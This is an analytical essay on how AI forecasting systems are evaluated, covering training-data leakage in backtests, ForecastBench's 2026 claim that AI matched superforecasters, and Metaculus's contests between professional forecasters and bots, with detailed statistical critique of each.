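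*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this is a general problem. (Stadie is also a lead author on the AIA paper.) Researchers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. But a model legitimately knows more about the period near its cutoff than about the months that follow, so its accuracy can decline over time without any leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs. Four of the five did significantly better on the older half, by as much as 0.061, and would have failed the usual check. Zhang and Stadie also proved that equal scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a backtest is free of leakage.

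Their model of partial memory explains why faint traces matter. Suppose the leaked information pulls the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the honest forecast toward the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times as large, and the Brier score squares it, so the forecaster saves a share

*w*(2 − *w*)

of its honest Brier score. If the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, the honest score is 0.36. A pull of one half moves the forecast to 70% and the score to 0.09, which is 75% of the saving from knowing the answer outright.

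They tested this by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including invented news-style articles about past forecasting questions. Only one copy's articles included the outcomes. A single article per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, which is three times the AIA Forecaster's lead, and 64 articles improved it by 0.063. The gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth.

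To separate leakage from fresher knowledge, Zhang and Stadie looked for a sudden jump in a model's advantage exactly at its cutoff, since the effect of background knowledge should fade gradually. They found a jump of 0.078 in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and no significant leakage in five other models. The method can miss leaks smaller than about 0.05, so a model with no detected leakage may still have enough to decide a close contest.

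Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, test whether models use later knowledge by choosing events that nobody could have predicted from the information given. If a model reads a company's 2019 earnings call and lists a coming pandemic among the risks, it is recalling the pandemic from its training data rather than forecasting it. They found signs of such recall when models predicted risks from earnings calls and picked election winners from the candidates' biographies. The test can prove that a model is using later knowledge, but it does not measure how much that knowledge improves an ordinary forecasting score.

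How much a model remembers about an event seems to depend on how widely the press covered it. In Li and colleagues' study, the instruction to forget closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics. Tan and colleagues found that models predicting stock trends did 147% better, in relative terms, on data from before their cutoffs. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models without search on 3,000 Polymarket questions and found the reverse. Four Claude models scored 0.01 to 0.03 worse on the older questions. Many of these markets were probably too obscure to appear much in the training data. If Zhang and Stadie are right, this result still does not prove that the models remembered nothing.

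### Defenses and their costs

The strongest protection against leaky search is to save the pages before the outcome is known. FutureSearch says it collects 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question in advance and has its bots search only this archive. El Lahib and colleagues point out that the published version of this system used live Google search to rank the saved pages. That would keep out later edits to the pages, but the rankings could still reflect later information. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking with simple word-matching methods or older models, though these would return worse results.

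An archive can also introduce its own selection effect. For *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built one from 18 million Reddit posts and comments and let each bot see only what users had written before a set date. Search improved the scores of eight of the nine models. But the researchers had kept markets only if an automated check found strong evidence on Reddit for the side that turned out to be right, which left 216 after they balanced topics and answers. This filter was likely to remove markets where Reddit users had confidently expected the wrong outcome, so the results probably overstate how much the archive would help on questions chosen in advance.

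Filtering out suspicious pages can inflate a bot's score in a similar way. Paleka and colleagues note that an edited article may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome. A forecaster at the time would have been misled by it, whereas a bot in a filtered backtest never sees it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a different approach, which checks the date of each claim while the model writes its forecast and makes the model start again without any claims dated after the forecast's cutoff.

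Testers need to leave a buffer between the model's cutoff and the first test question to reduce the risk that the model remembers the answers. Paleka and colleagues suggest a few months, but the model's release date is the only strict limit, since a company cannot have trained a model on events after releasing it. Using the release date would have excluded much of the AIA paper's main test, because its ForecastBench questions began resolving in July 2024 and OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Developers can guard against logical leakage by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have resolved by the time of the test. This removes most long-range questions, including the one about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday, so a clean backtest mainly measures short-range forecasting.

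### Whether a good backtest predicts live results

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* said in August 2026 that nobody yet knew how well backtests on saved pages agree with live performance. FutureSearch, which relies on such backtests to develop its product, warns its readers not to treat benchmark scores as a reason to trust forecasts.

The most direct evidence comes from finance. *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) gave 22 combinations of models and research software the same kinds of tasks on events from three periods: before the model's cutoff, after the cutoff but already resolved, and still in the future. The tasks, scored from 0 to 1 with higher better, included forecasting share prices, ranking companies by returns and predicting figures in company accounts. In most comparisons, scores were higher for events before the cutoff than for later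 ones, though Zhang and Stadie's work shows that some of the gap could reflect fresher knowledge.

The comparison between resolved and future events is more informative, because neither should be in the model's memory. Stronger controls on search brought the backtest scores closer to the live ones. The strictest setting rejected any page that contained later information or had an uncertain date. This supports using a backtest with strict search controls for quick feedback during development. Ranking combinations with similar scores would require much closer agreement with live results, because the 22 combinations ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 in the backtest and the top two were only 0.005 apart.

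## ForecastBench: the 2026 claim that AI matches superforecasters

Backtests can leak answers because the answers are already known. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this on its benchmark, ForecastBench, by asking only about events that have not happened yet. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the results, notes that this leaves no risk of answers reaching a model through its training data. But the institute collected forecasts from superforecasters only once, in July 2024, and the AI systems it described two years later as their likely equals answered none of the same questions. The dispute over the claim is mostly about how to compare forecasters who answered different questions.

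### How the benchmark works

Every two weeks the institute publishes 500 questions. Half are "market questions" taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are "dataset questions", which a program writes by filling in templates from public data on subjects such as share prices, inflation and armed conflict. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period late in 2025 than in an average 30 days of the year before. Forecasters give one probability for each market question. For each dataset question they give up to eight, each for a different date between a week and ten years ahead.

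The institute fixes each set of questions ten days before the forecasts are due and includes each market's price on that day. AI developers get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves too little time to answer them by hand, according to Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) in *ForecastBench*, the conference version of the paper that introduced the benchmark. Systems on the main leaderboard may use search, several models or any other tool. Their overall score is the average of their scores on the two kinds of question.

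To compare forecasters who answered different questions, the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's squared error. For a market question, the estimate is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If that price was 70% and the event happened, the price's squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04, for an adjusted score of −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market price.

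Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' results, by fitting

score = forecaster's average level + question's difficulty + error

to all the scores at once. The method links forecasters through others who answered both sets of questions, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 in 2024 on questions where an older model scored 0.13. In 2026 the same model scores 0.16 on new questions, and a new system scores 0.13 on them. The older model did 0.03 worse, so the method treats the new questions as 0.03 harder. The new system's 0.13 then counts as 0.10, level with the superforecasters.

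This works only if the older model's skill has stayed the same. Zhang and Stadie found that most of the models they tested became less accurate in the months after their knowledge cutoffs. If stale knowledge caused 0.01 of the older model's decline, the new questions were only 0.02 harder, and the new system's score should count as 0.11. Aging models therefore make new systems look better than they are. The institute reduces this bias by dropping models from the estimate a year after their cutoffs and giving forecasters the current value of each data series, so the remaining error may be small. But the comparison with superforecasters depends on a long chain of these adjustments. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that even GPT-4.5, released that February, had answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters.

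The institute also tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. The adjusted rankings correlated at 0.91 with true ability, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and public data.

New systems wait 50 days before they appear on the main leaderboard, because the institute found that it needs about that long to estimate their accuracy reliably. In the meantime, it lists them on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and needs at least 225 of them to have resolved. That usually takes about ten days. Luck still matters after 50 days, since only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions at that point stay there.

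### The July 2026 claim

On July 16, 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

The institute tested several leading systems against the superforecasters' median forecast, with equal accuracy as the null hypothesis. If the gap in scores follows a bell curve, each p-value gives the number of standard errors by which the system trailed the superforecasters.

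| Developer | One-sided p-value | Distance behind, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 | 1.1 |

None of the gaps was large enough to rule out equal accuracy. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which the institute said no AI had done before. The institute considered this significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and base rates, which language models do well. One anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, led by three from the developer Torchcast, compared with only one entry shortly before the announcement.

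The institute cautioned in the same post that its human forecasts dated from 2024, that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable with time, and that the results could shift as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals overlapped substantially, so the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

Even so, AI had improved faster than most forecasts of its progress. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated the trend in scores and projected parity in May 2027, with an interval from April 2026 to May 2028. In a survey the institute published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033.

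### What an equivalence test would add

De Neufville explained to his readers that the institute's "parity" meant "statistically indistinguishable" from skilled forecasters. This is a weaker claim than parity, since almost any two forecasters will be statistically indistinguishable on a test with few questions.

The market questions show how much uncertainty remained. On August 11, Dominus calculated that Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, so Cassi led by 0.0047. The published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.0089 for Cassi and 0.0086 for the superforecasters. Since the two answered different questions, the standard error of the gap is

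√(0.0089² + 0.0086²) ≈ 0.012

The 95% interval for the true gap then runs from Cassi being 0.029 better to 0.020 worse. GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by the same 0.020 overall in October 2025, when the institute reported that superforecasters still outperformed every model.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice. The test assumes that the true gap is at least that large, and concludes equivalence only if the data rule out such a gap in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval must fall within the margin. Here that interval runs from 0.025 better to 0.016 worse for the AI, so equivalence would require a margin above 0.025. A reader who only wants to know whether the AI is at least as good can ignore the better side, and a margin above 0.016 would then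 be enough.

Both margins are too wide to mean much. On market questions in 2024, the public's median forecast scored 0.089 and the superforecasters' scored 0.074, a gap of 0.015. In a test with a margin of 0.016, that gap would count as too small to matter.

A margin of 0.01 would be more informative, but it would require roughly 13 times as many independent questions on each side for two equally good forecasters to have an 80% chance of passing. That many questions would reduce the standard error from 0.012 to about 0.0034.

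None of this suggests that the AI systems are worse. The best single estimate for Cassi's system is close to equal accuracy. Wilson reports that in Metaculus's latest live contest, where professional forecasters and bots answered the same questions, the professionals led by a negligible 0.26 points. The evidence shows that the best systems are close to top human forecasters, but how close is less certain than the word "parity" implies.

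Cassi's lead on market questions also depended on a narrow set of them. The entry is dated May 10, 2026, and it passed the superforecasters on June 29, when the 50-day waiting period ended. Its score then covered only questions that had resolved within seven weeks, while the superforecasters' score covered questions that had resolved over two years. As in backtests, questions with distant deadlines can usually resolve that early only if the answer is yes, so a forecaster who leans toward yes may look better than the market for a while.

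### Thirty-nine people in July 2024

Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days. Each first worked alone on 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. About halfway through, the researchers let them see each other's forecasts and reasoning, discuss the questions, and forecast on other questions. Every question received at least three forecasts, and eight on average. The institute uses the median of these forecasts.

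Of the 90 market questions in the set, 57 had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters also had 521 scored forecasts on dataset questions, but these came from about 110 questions, each scored on several dates, so they provide much less information than 521 separate questions would. The institute weights market and dataset questions equally, so half of the human score depends on those 57 market questions.

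Good Judgment replied to the July claim eight days later. It sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial reason to object, but its objections can be checked.

Its main criticism was that the institute compared steadily improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". The skill of superforecasters in 2024 is still a meaningful standard in 2026, but the chain of estimates connecting the two years is a problem, especially for dataset questions. People may also have improved since 2024, partly by using AI themselves.

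Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The group stage weakens the first objection, although a few days of discussion is less than a regular team would get. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published by Good Judgment in April 2026, says that even the company's basic assignments use 16 or more superforecasters per question, along with structured ways of combining forecasts and groups that challenge the result. The Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams were more accurate than individuals, so the benchmark probably understates what a superforecasting team can do. The objection about updating applies equally to the AI systems, which also submit one set of forecasts per round. Frequent updating is part of a professional forecaster's job, but ForecastBench does not measure it for either side.

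Good Judgment's strongest objection is to the choice of questions. It noted that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record or whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. It would prefer questions that decision-makers need answered, which often have little data behind them. The company also observed that AI developers now know the templates and sources for the dataset questions and can practice on them, whereas the superforecasters first saw them in 2024. That could raise a system's score on ForecastBench without making it better at anything else. The institute limited its claim to ForecastBench, so these points matter most to readers who want to apply the result to other kinds of forecasting.

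Good Judgment says it has not found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, but admits the sample is small. It has not published those comparisons.

### Testing 527 entries at once

Developers can submit as many systems as they like, and the institute tests new ones every two weeks. A participant in the February survey, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Something like this happened on the preliminary leaderboard, where four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one did by mid-April, after more questions had resolved. Luck also played some part in the results of the 17 entries that ranked above the superforecasters in July, although the institute's analysis suggested that such early results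 are fairly stable.

Dominus tested which of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions beat the market. For each entry, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples from its questions, with repeats allowed, and used the variation in its average score to calculate a 95% confidence interval for its advantage or disadvantage against the market price.

Running 527 such tests creates a multiple-comparisons problem. If every entry were exactly as good as the market, 2.5% of the intervals, or about 13, would still show the entry beating the market. But 437 entries were clearly worse than the market. Among the other 90, chance alone would produce about two apparent winners, and Dominus found two: Cassi's system and the superforecaster median.

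A common way to handle this is to control the false discovery rate, the share of announced findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method does so by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest *k* for which

*k*-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × *k* / 527

It then accepts the *k* smallest as findings. On average, no more than 5% of findings accepted this way should be false.

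In the losing direction, 442 entries passed, up from 437 before the correction. The count rose because the threshold for the 442nd entry was 0.05 × 442 / 527, or about 0.042, which is more lenient than the 0.025 behind the uncorrected intervals. No entry passed in the winning direction. Cassi had the smallest p-value, 0.004, but its threshold was 0.05 / 527, or 0.000095. The superforecasters had the second smallest, 0.017, and their threshold was 0.00019.

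The lack of winners is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test was badly suited to finding one or two good forecasters among hundreds of poor ones. With 2,000 samples, the smallest p-value the method could produce was 0.0005, and at least six entries would have needed that p-value for any to pass. More samples would not have changed the result for Cassi.

Dominus also described the 442 as worse than the price they "were handed", but the benchmark's adjusted scores compare them with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate. Some of the 442 might not be significantly worse than the older price. The counts depend on Dominus's own processing of the data, which nobody else appears to have repeated in public.

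### When a forecaster can be tested alone

A researcher who names one forecaster before seeing the results runs only one test, so the p-value needs no correction for the other forecasters. Dominus reported uncorrected p-values for both apparent winners because other people had named them weeks earlier.

This reasoning works for the superforecasters because the institute recruited them in 2024 for their past records, before any of the benchmark's questions had resolved. Their p-value of 0.017 is decent evidence that they beat the market on these questions, though it assumes the 57 questions were independent.

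It works less well for Cassi. The institute named Cassi's system in July because it was at the top of the same leaderboard, based on many of the same results that Dominus tested in August. Suppose that none of the 90 entries had any real advantage and their scores were independent. The chance that the best of them would reach a p-value of 0.004 or lower is

1 − 0.996⁹⁰ ≈ 30%

The entries answered many of the same questions, so the true chance is probably lower, but it is well above 0.4%. A clean test would use only forecasts that Cassi's system made after the July announcement.

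### What copying the price earns

Each market question comes with a recent price, so a system can do well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted exactly the price it was given.

Dominus worked out how much a copier would score. On market questions, the Brier Index is

(1 − √(*C* + *a*)) × 100

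where *a* is the forecaster's adjusted score and *C* is the average squared error of the due-date price across the benchmark's market questions, 0.0769 in August 2026. A forecaster who submits the due-date price has an *a* of 0 and an index of 72.3. The older price that comes with the questions is less accurate by 0.0076, which lowers the index to 70.9.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions | Gap to the due-date price (lower is better) |
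|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | −0.022 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | −0.017 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.3 | 0 |
| Copying the price supplied with the question | 70.9 | +0.008 |
| The institute's own models, with the price | 68.1 | about +0.025 |
| The institute's own models, without it | 51.5 | about +0.16 |

Copying the supplied price scores 70.93, and 204 of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard did no better. Dominus treats 70.93 as the zero point, arguing that nobody saw the due-date price. But systems with search tools can look up the current price when they submit, and Bastani and colleagues pointed out that copying that price would score better than copying the supplied one. For those systems, 72.3 is the fairer zero point, and Cassi's system still beats it by 4.3 points.

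The last two rows come from an experiment in which the institute ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. The models scored better with the price in 29 of 30 runs, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored better on average than their adjusted forecasts did.

A forecast close to the market price does not prove that the forecaster copied it. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecast will be close to the price. Superforecasters used the prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Using an accurate price is good forecasting, but it is harder to tell whether the forecaster adds anything to it.

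Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, measured how much forecasts add to the market price in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It fitted one statistical model that predicted outcomes from the market price alone and another that also used the forecaster's probability, then compared the average logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. Across 25 rounds, adding forecasts from the institute's standard runs of leading LLMs improved this average by only about 0.001, with no upward trend over two years. Adding the superforecasters' forecasts improved it by about 0.09, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes rose by about 9%.

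The comparison exaggerates the difference in judgment. The superforecasters' price data dated from July 12, 2024, but their forecasts were due on July 21. Between those dates a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and on July 21 Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. The superforecasters could follow this news, but most of the standard models could not. On the same questions, the older price scored 0.131 in the Vaticinus analysis, and the due-date price scored 0.100 in Dominus's. Much of the superforecasters' advantage over the older price may therefore have come from newer information. Their lead over the due-date price was smaller, with a score of 0.083 against 0.100.

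The finding also provides little evidence about systems like Cassi's. Outside developers' entries, which often search the web, did somewhat better than the standard models in the Vaticinus analysis, at 0.004, though most of that depended on one good round. Vaticinus came out in June, before Cassi's May entry had reached the main leaderboard.

### Why the superforecasters' score fell

On April 9, 2026, the superforecasters had an index of 80.3 on market questions. By August 10 it was 75.6, although nobody had changed a forecast. Their adjusted score was still −0.0173. What had changed was *C*, the market's own average error, which rose from 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved:

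April: (1 − √(0.0562 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 80.3

August: (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 75.6

The institute adds the same *C* to everyone's score, so this change lowered every forecaster's index and could not alter the ranking. Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters because its adjusted score was better. But a reader who compared the AI's August score with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly conclude that the humans were still well ahead.

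The change also affects how large a gap looks. In April, Good Judgment compared the superforecasters' 80.3 with 75.8 for the best AI and said the AI's error was about 50% larger. If both had kept the same adjusted scores until August, the AI's error would have looked about 33% larger. The adjusted scores themselves are a safer basis for comparisons over time.

Unlike the Brier score, the index is also not strictly proper, as the Forecasting Research Institute conceded in a reply to a reader. A forecaster trying to maximize it could therefore sometimes gain by misstating a probability. This flaw does not affect the rankings.

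### The Financial Times test on interest rates

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The backtest started in November 2024 and controlled what information the AI had. By Good Judgment's account, the AI only matched the market. Its explanations suggest why. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

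The company cites the September 2025 meeting as an example of its superforecasters' edge on these decisions. Before the Fed cut rates at that meeting, the superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was at times below 90%.

One Fed meeting can prove little about forecasting skill. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064, so the superforecasters gained less than 0.01 by being certain. Had the Fed held rates, they would have scored 1 and the market 0.85. The Fed makes about eight scheduled decisions a year, so a test that began in November 2024 had covered only about 14 by July 2026. Markets also price most of these decisions accurately, which leaves little room to do better. Matching the market on them does not show whether the AI could beat a less accurate price.

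### The new human round

In July the institute promised a new round of superforecasts for fall 2026, with updated dataset questions and a new format that asks for ranges of possible values. As of early December, it does not appear to have published results from the new round.

If superforecasters and current AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, the institute can compare them directly, without a chain of older models. It can use paired differences, which vary less than scores from separate sets of questions. Dominus's interval for the superforecasters implies that the gap between their score and the market's had a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question. If the gap between superforecasters and an AI system varies by the same amount, showing equality within 0.01 would take about 360 independent market questions. With 90 questions, the number in 2024, the institute could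 show equality within about 0.02. The results would also be slow, since only 57 of the 90 questions from 2024 had resolved after two years.

Good Judgment argues that another round like the last one would only "reset the clock". It wants an ongoing contest in which both sides update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions. It has publicly invited others to join.

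## Metaculus: professional forecasters against bots, 2024 to 2026

Part of what Good Judgment asked for already existed. Since July 2024, Metaculus has run a contest in which its professional forecasters, called Pros, and a large field of bots answer the same questions within the same few days. Metaculus says the series, now called FutureEval, has three seasons a year, each with 300 to 500 questions and $50,000 in prizes for the bots' developers. The company also hires out its Pros to clients, so it has some interest in their winning.

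### How the design limits selection

The Spring 2026 season ran from January 7 to April 15. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and the bots had 90 minutes to answer it. Metaculus eventually scored 297 questions. Ten Pros had answered 99 of these, which Metaculus drew at random from each week's upcoming questions, subject to some scheduling limits. The Pros worked in a private tournament, so bots could not copy their forecasts.

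With 173 bots in the field, some were bound to do well on the Pros' 99 questions by luck. Metaculus therefore ranked the bots on the other 198 questions and chose the top ten as the team to compare with the Pros. Four of the ten bots that scored highest on the Pros' questions, including Cassi AI's, were not on that team. Picking the team from the Pros' questions would have added those four and given the bots credit for any luck they had there.

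Metaculus takes the median of each team's yes-or-no forecasts and compares the two medians using a head-to-head score. The score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. Suppose the bots give an event an 8% chance and the Pros give it 5%. The bots score 100 × ln(0.08/0.05), or about +47, if it happens, and 100 × ln(0.92/0.95), or about −3, if it doesn't. A season average of −20 means the bots' probability for the actual outcome was typically about 18% lower than the Pros', and an average of −1 means it was about 1% lower.

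### Six seasons

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1, calculated from the p-value |

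The Pros clearly won three of the first four seasons. The bots appeared to fall further behind, but Metaculus pointed out that the intervals were wide enough for the true gap to have been about 15 points throughout. The 2024 seasons also had only yes-or-no questions, while the 2025 seasons added numeric and multiple-choice ones, which the bots handled worse. The Pros may have improved too, and those Metaculus asked credited learning to work as a team more than better AI tools.

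The bots gained 18.8 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, about four standard errors, which is much too large a change to be luck. The intervals also imply that the gap between the teams varied by about 42 points from one question to the next in mid-2025 and by only about 18 in spring 2026, so the two sides agreed far more often by then. Better models and better programs around them each explain part of the change. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run many different models on one simple prompt. The best of them finished 2nd of 96 bots in mid-2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as outside developers' more elaborate systems overtook it.

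Metaculus held a bot tournament in the fall of 2025 but lists no comparison with Pros for it, so there is no result between those two. In May 2026 a Metaculus review, *AI Forecasting in 2026*, reported that the Pros had won every comparison so far, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* newsletter said the same. Both were correct, but the latest published comparison dated from June 2025. The spring season had ended in April with the two sides nearly level, and Metaculus did not publish that result until September 2. For much of 2026, anyone citing the newest published figures would have credited the Pros with a 20-point lead that had almost disappeared.

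### "Pros beat bots"

Metaculus headed its 2025 reports "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" and "Pros Maintain Clear Lead". The evidence supported both claims, with a p-value of 0.00001 for the second. The spring 2026 report, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), still put the win first, and the verdict in the summer report's title also begins with "Pros Beat Bots". But the Pros led by only 0.7 standard errors in spring and by less than 0.1 in summer.

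The Forecasting Research Institute had described similar evidence very differently. The best AI system on its benchmark trailed the superforecasters by 0.2 standard errors, and the institute announced likely parity. Anyone who read only the headlines would conclude that AI had caught up on one benchmark and lost on the other, even though AI was slightly behind on both by an amount that luck could easily produce. People who object when a company turns a tiny, uncertain lead into "AI beats humans" should object equally to "Pros beat bots", though Wilson explains in the text of both reports that the pros' lead was not significant.

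The summer season's two-sided p-value of 0.935 corresponds to a gap of about 0.08 standard errors, not a 93.5% chance that the two teams were equal. The measured gap was 0.26 points, so the standard error must have been about 0.26 / 0.08, or 3.2 points. Wilson also reports a p-value of 0.784 for the change since spring, which implies nearly the same standard error. The summer test was therefore less precise than the spring one, even though the measured gap was smaller.

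The precision-weighted average of the two 2026 seasons is about −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1. The 90% interval, which an equivalence test uses, runs from −3.6 to 1.6, so the data support parity within 4 points. Four points is the gap between forecasting 70% and 67% for something that happens. This range is far narrower than the one from ForecastBench's market questions. However, nobody set the 4-point margin in advance, and the calculation treats the questions as independent and the two seasons as repeats of one contest.

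Other ways of scoring the spring contest produce different winners. The Pros did better than the bots on about 63 of the 99 questions (64%). If each team were equally likely to do better on any question, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. A writer who wanted a statistically significant win for the Pros could have reported that test. But counting wins ignores their size, and the bots tended to win by more. In the example of the 5% and 8% forecasts, the Pros do better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is nearly always, but they gain only 3 points each time and lose 47 when it does happen. Counting wins would favor the more confident team even if its confidence was unjustified.

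The bots led the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones, so reporting only the numeric questions would have favored the bots. Metaculus gave all three figures and warned that the samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

The ranking of individuals also depends on whether it uses total or average scores. Nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot in spring, but Metaculus ranked people and bots by total points, and a missed question earns nothing. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot from the forecasting company Preseen, answered 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th, though its average score was higher than that of six of the ten Pros. That average is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 11 to 35 points. Ranking by totals is a reasonable defense against short lucky runs, but some of the Pros'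 dominance in that table came from answering more questions. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

### What the contest leaves out

All the questions resolve within months, because each season needs a result. So the contest provides no evidence about forecasts several years ahead, which are also the hardest to test in other ways.

In spring the Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments, whereas the bots had the last 90 minutes of that period. The short window is less unfair to the bots than the difference in time suggests, because De Neufville estimates that a language model does research in half an hour that would take him a week, and forecasting last gives the bots the freshest news. The Pros' advantage is that they can correct one another as a team, while Metaculus takes the median of ten bots that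 never see each other's reasoning.

"Bots" in the headline also refers only to the best ten. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros. Metaculus chose its Pros for their records too, so the comparison is fair, but it does not describe typical bots or typical users of the site.

Annulling questions could distort a contest if one side tends to do better on the annulled ones. In spring, organizers annulled only 1 of the Pros' 100 questions, compared with 29 of the 227 that only bots answered. Annulment therefore hardly affected the main result, and any effect was on which bots were chosen for the team.

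Some developers also found a way to raise their bots' scores without forecasting better. The number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month must be a whole number, but Metaculus originally accepted forecasts on such questions over a continuous range. Bots could submit a distribution with a spike at every whole number and nothing in between, which people drawing a curve on a screen could not easily do. Metaculus removed this advantage by converting such questions to a different format. But it also refuses numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, which spares bots the penalty for their worst mistakes.

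### The Metaculus Cup and its two denominators

Most press claims about bots on Metaculus come from a different competition, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both humans and bots. Metaculus publishes new questions every week and offers $5,000 in prizes in the current season. *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* (Booth, 2025), published in the Guardian, reported that ManticAI, from a start-up co-founded by a former Google DeepMind researcher, came eighth in the summer Cup, which covered 60 events.

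A high place in a tournament is more impressive when more people were really competing for it. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives the results of Metaculus's own bots in three Cups, along with the total number of entrants and the number who answered more than 75% of the questions.

| Cup | Bot's place | Among all entrants | Among frequent forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | of 551 (top 7%) | of 51 (top 73%) |
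| Fall 2025 | 23rd | of 539 (top 4%) | of 42 (top 55%) |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | of 1,130 (top 3%) | of 54 (top 61%) |

The bot ranks the same in both columns because nobody who skipped many questions finished above it. Points add up over a season, so someone who answers only five questions has little chance of a high total, however good those forecasts are. Most of the 551 entrants in the summer of 2025 answered too few questions to have a realistic chance of placing high, so a bot that answers everything will beat nearly all of them even if its forecasts are only slightly better than average.

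Between the fall of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Metaculus bots' place fell from 23rd to 33rd, yet their percentile among all entrants improved, from 4% to 3%, because the number of entrants had doubled. Among frequent forecasters, whose number had risen only from 42 to 54, the bots slipped from the top 55% to the top 61%. A company could truthfully have advertised the better percentile as progress. (Metaculus had also switched from a Google model to an Anthropic one.)

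Frequent forecasters are a stricter comparison than all entrants, though perhaps too strict for the phrase "better than humans", since people who answer dozens of questions for a small prize are keener and probably better than most. A rank in the middle of that group is respectable. ManticAI's eighth place was in the top 1.5% of all entrants and about the top 16% of frequent forecasters, both strong results.

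People's impression of how well bots did in the spring 2026 Cup depends on which bot they hear about. Preseen, the company de Neufville works with, came third, and the Metaculus bot that came 33rd did not attract the same attention.

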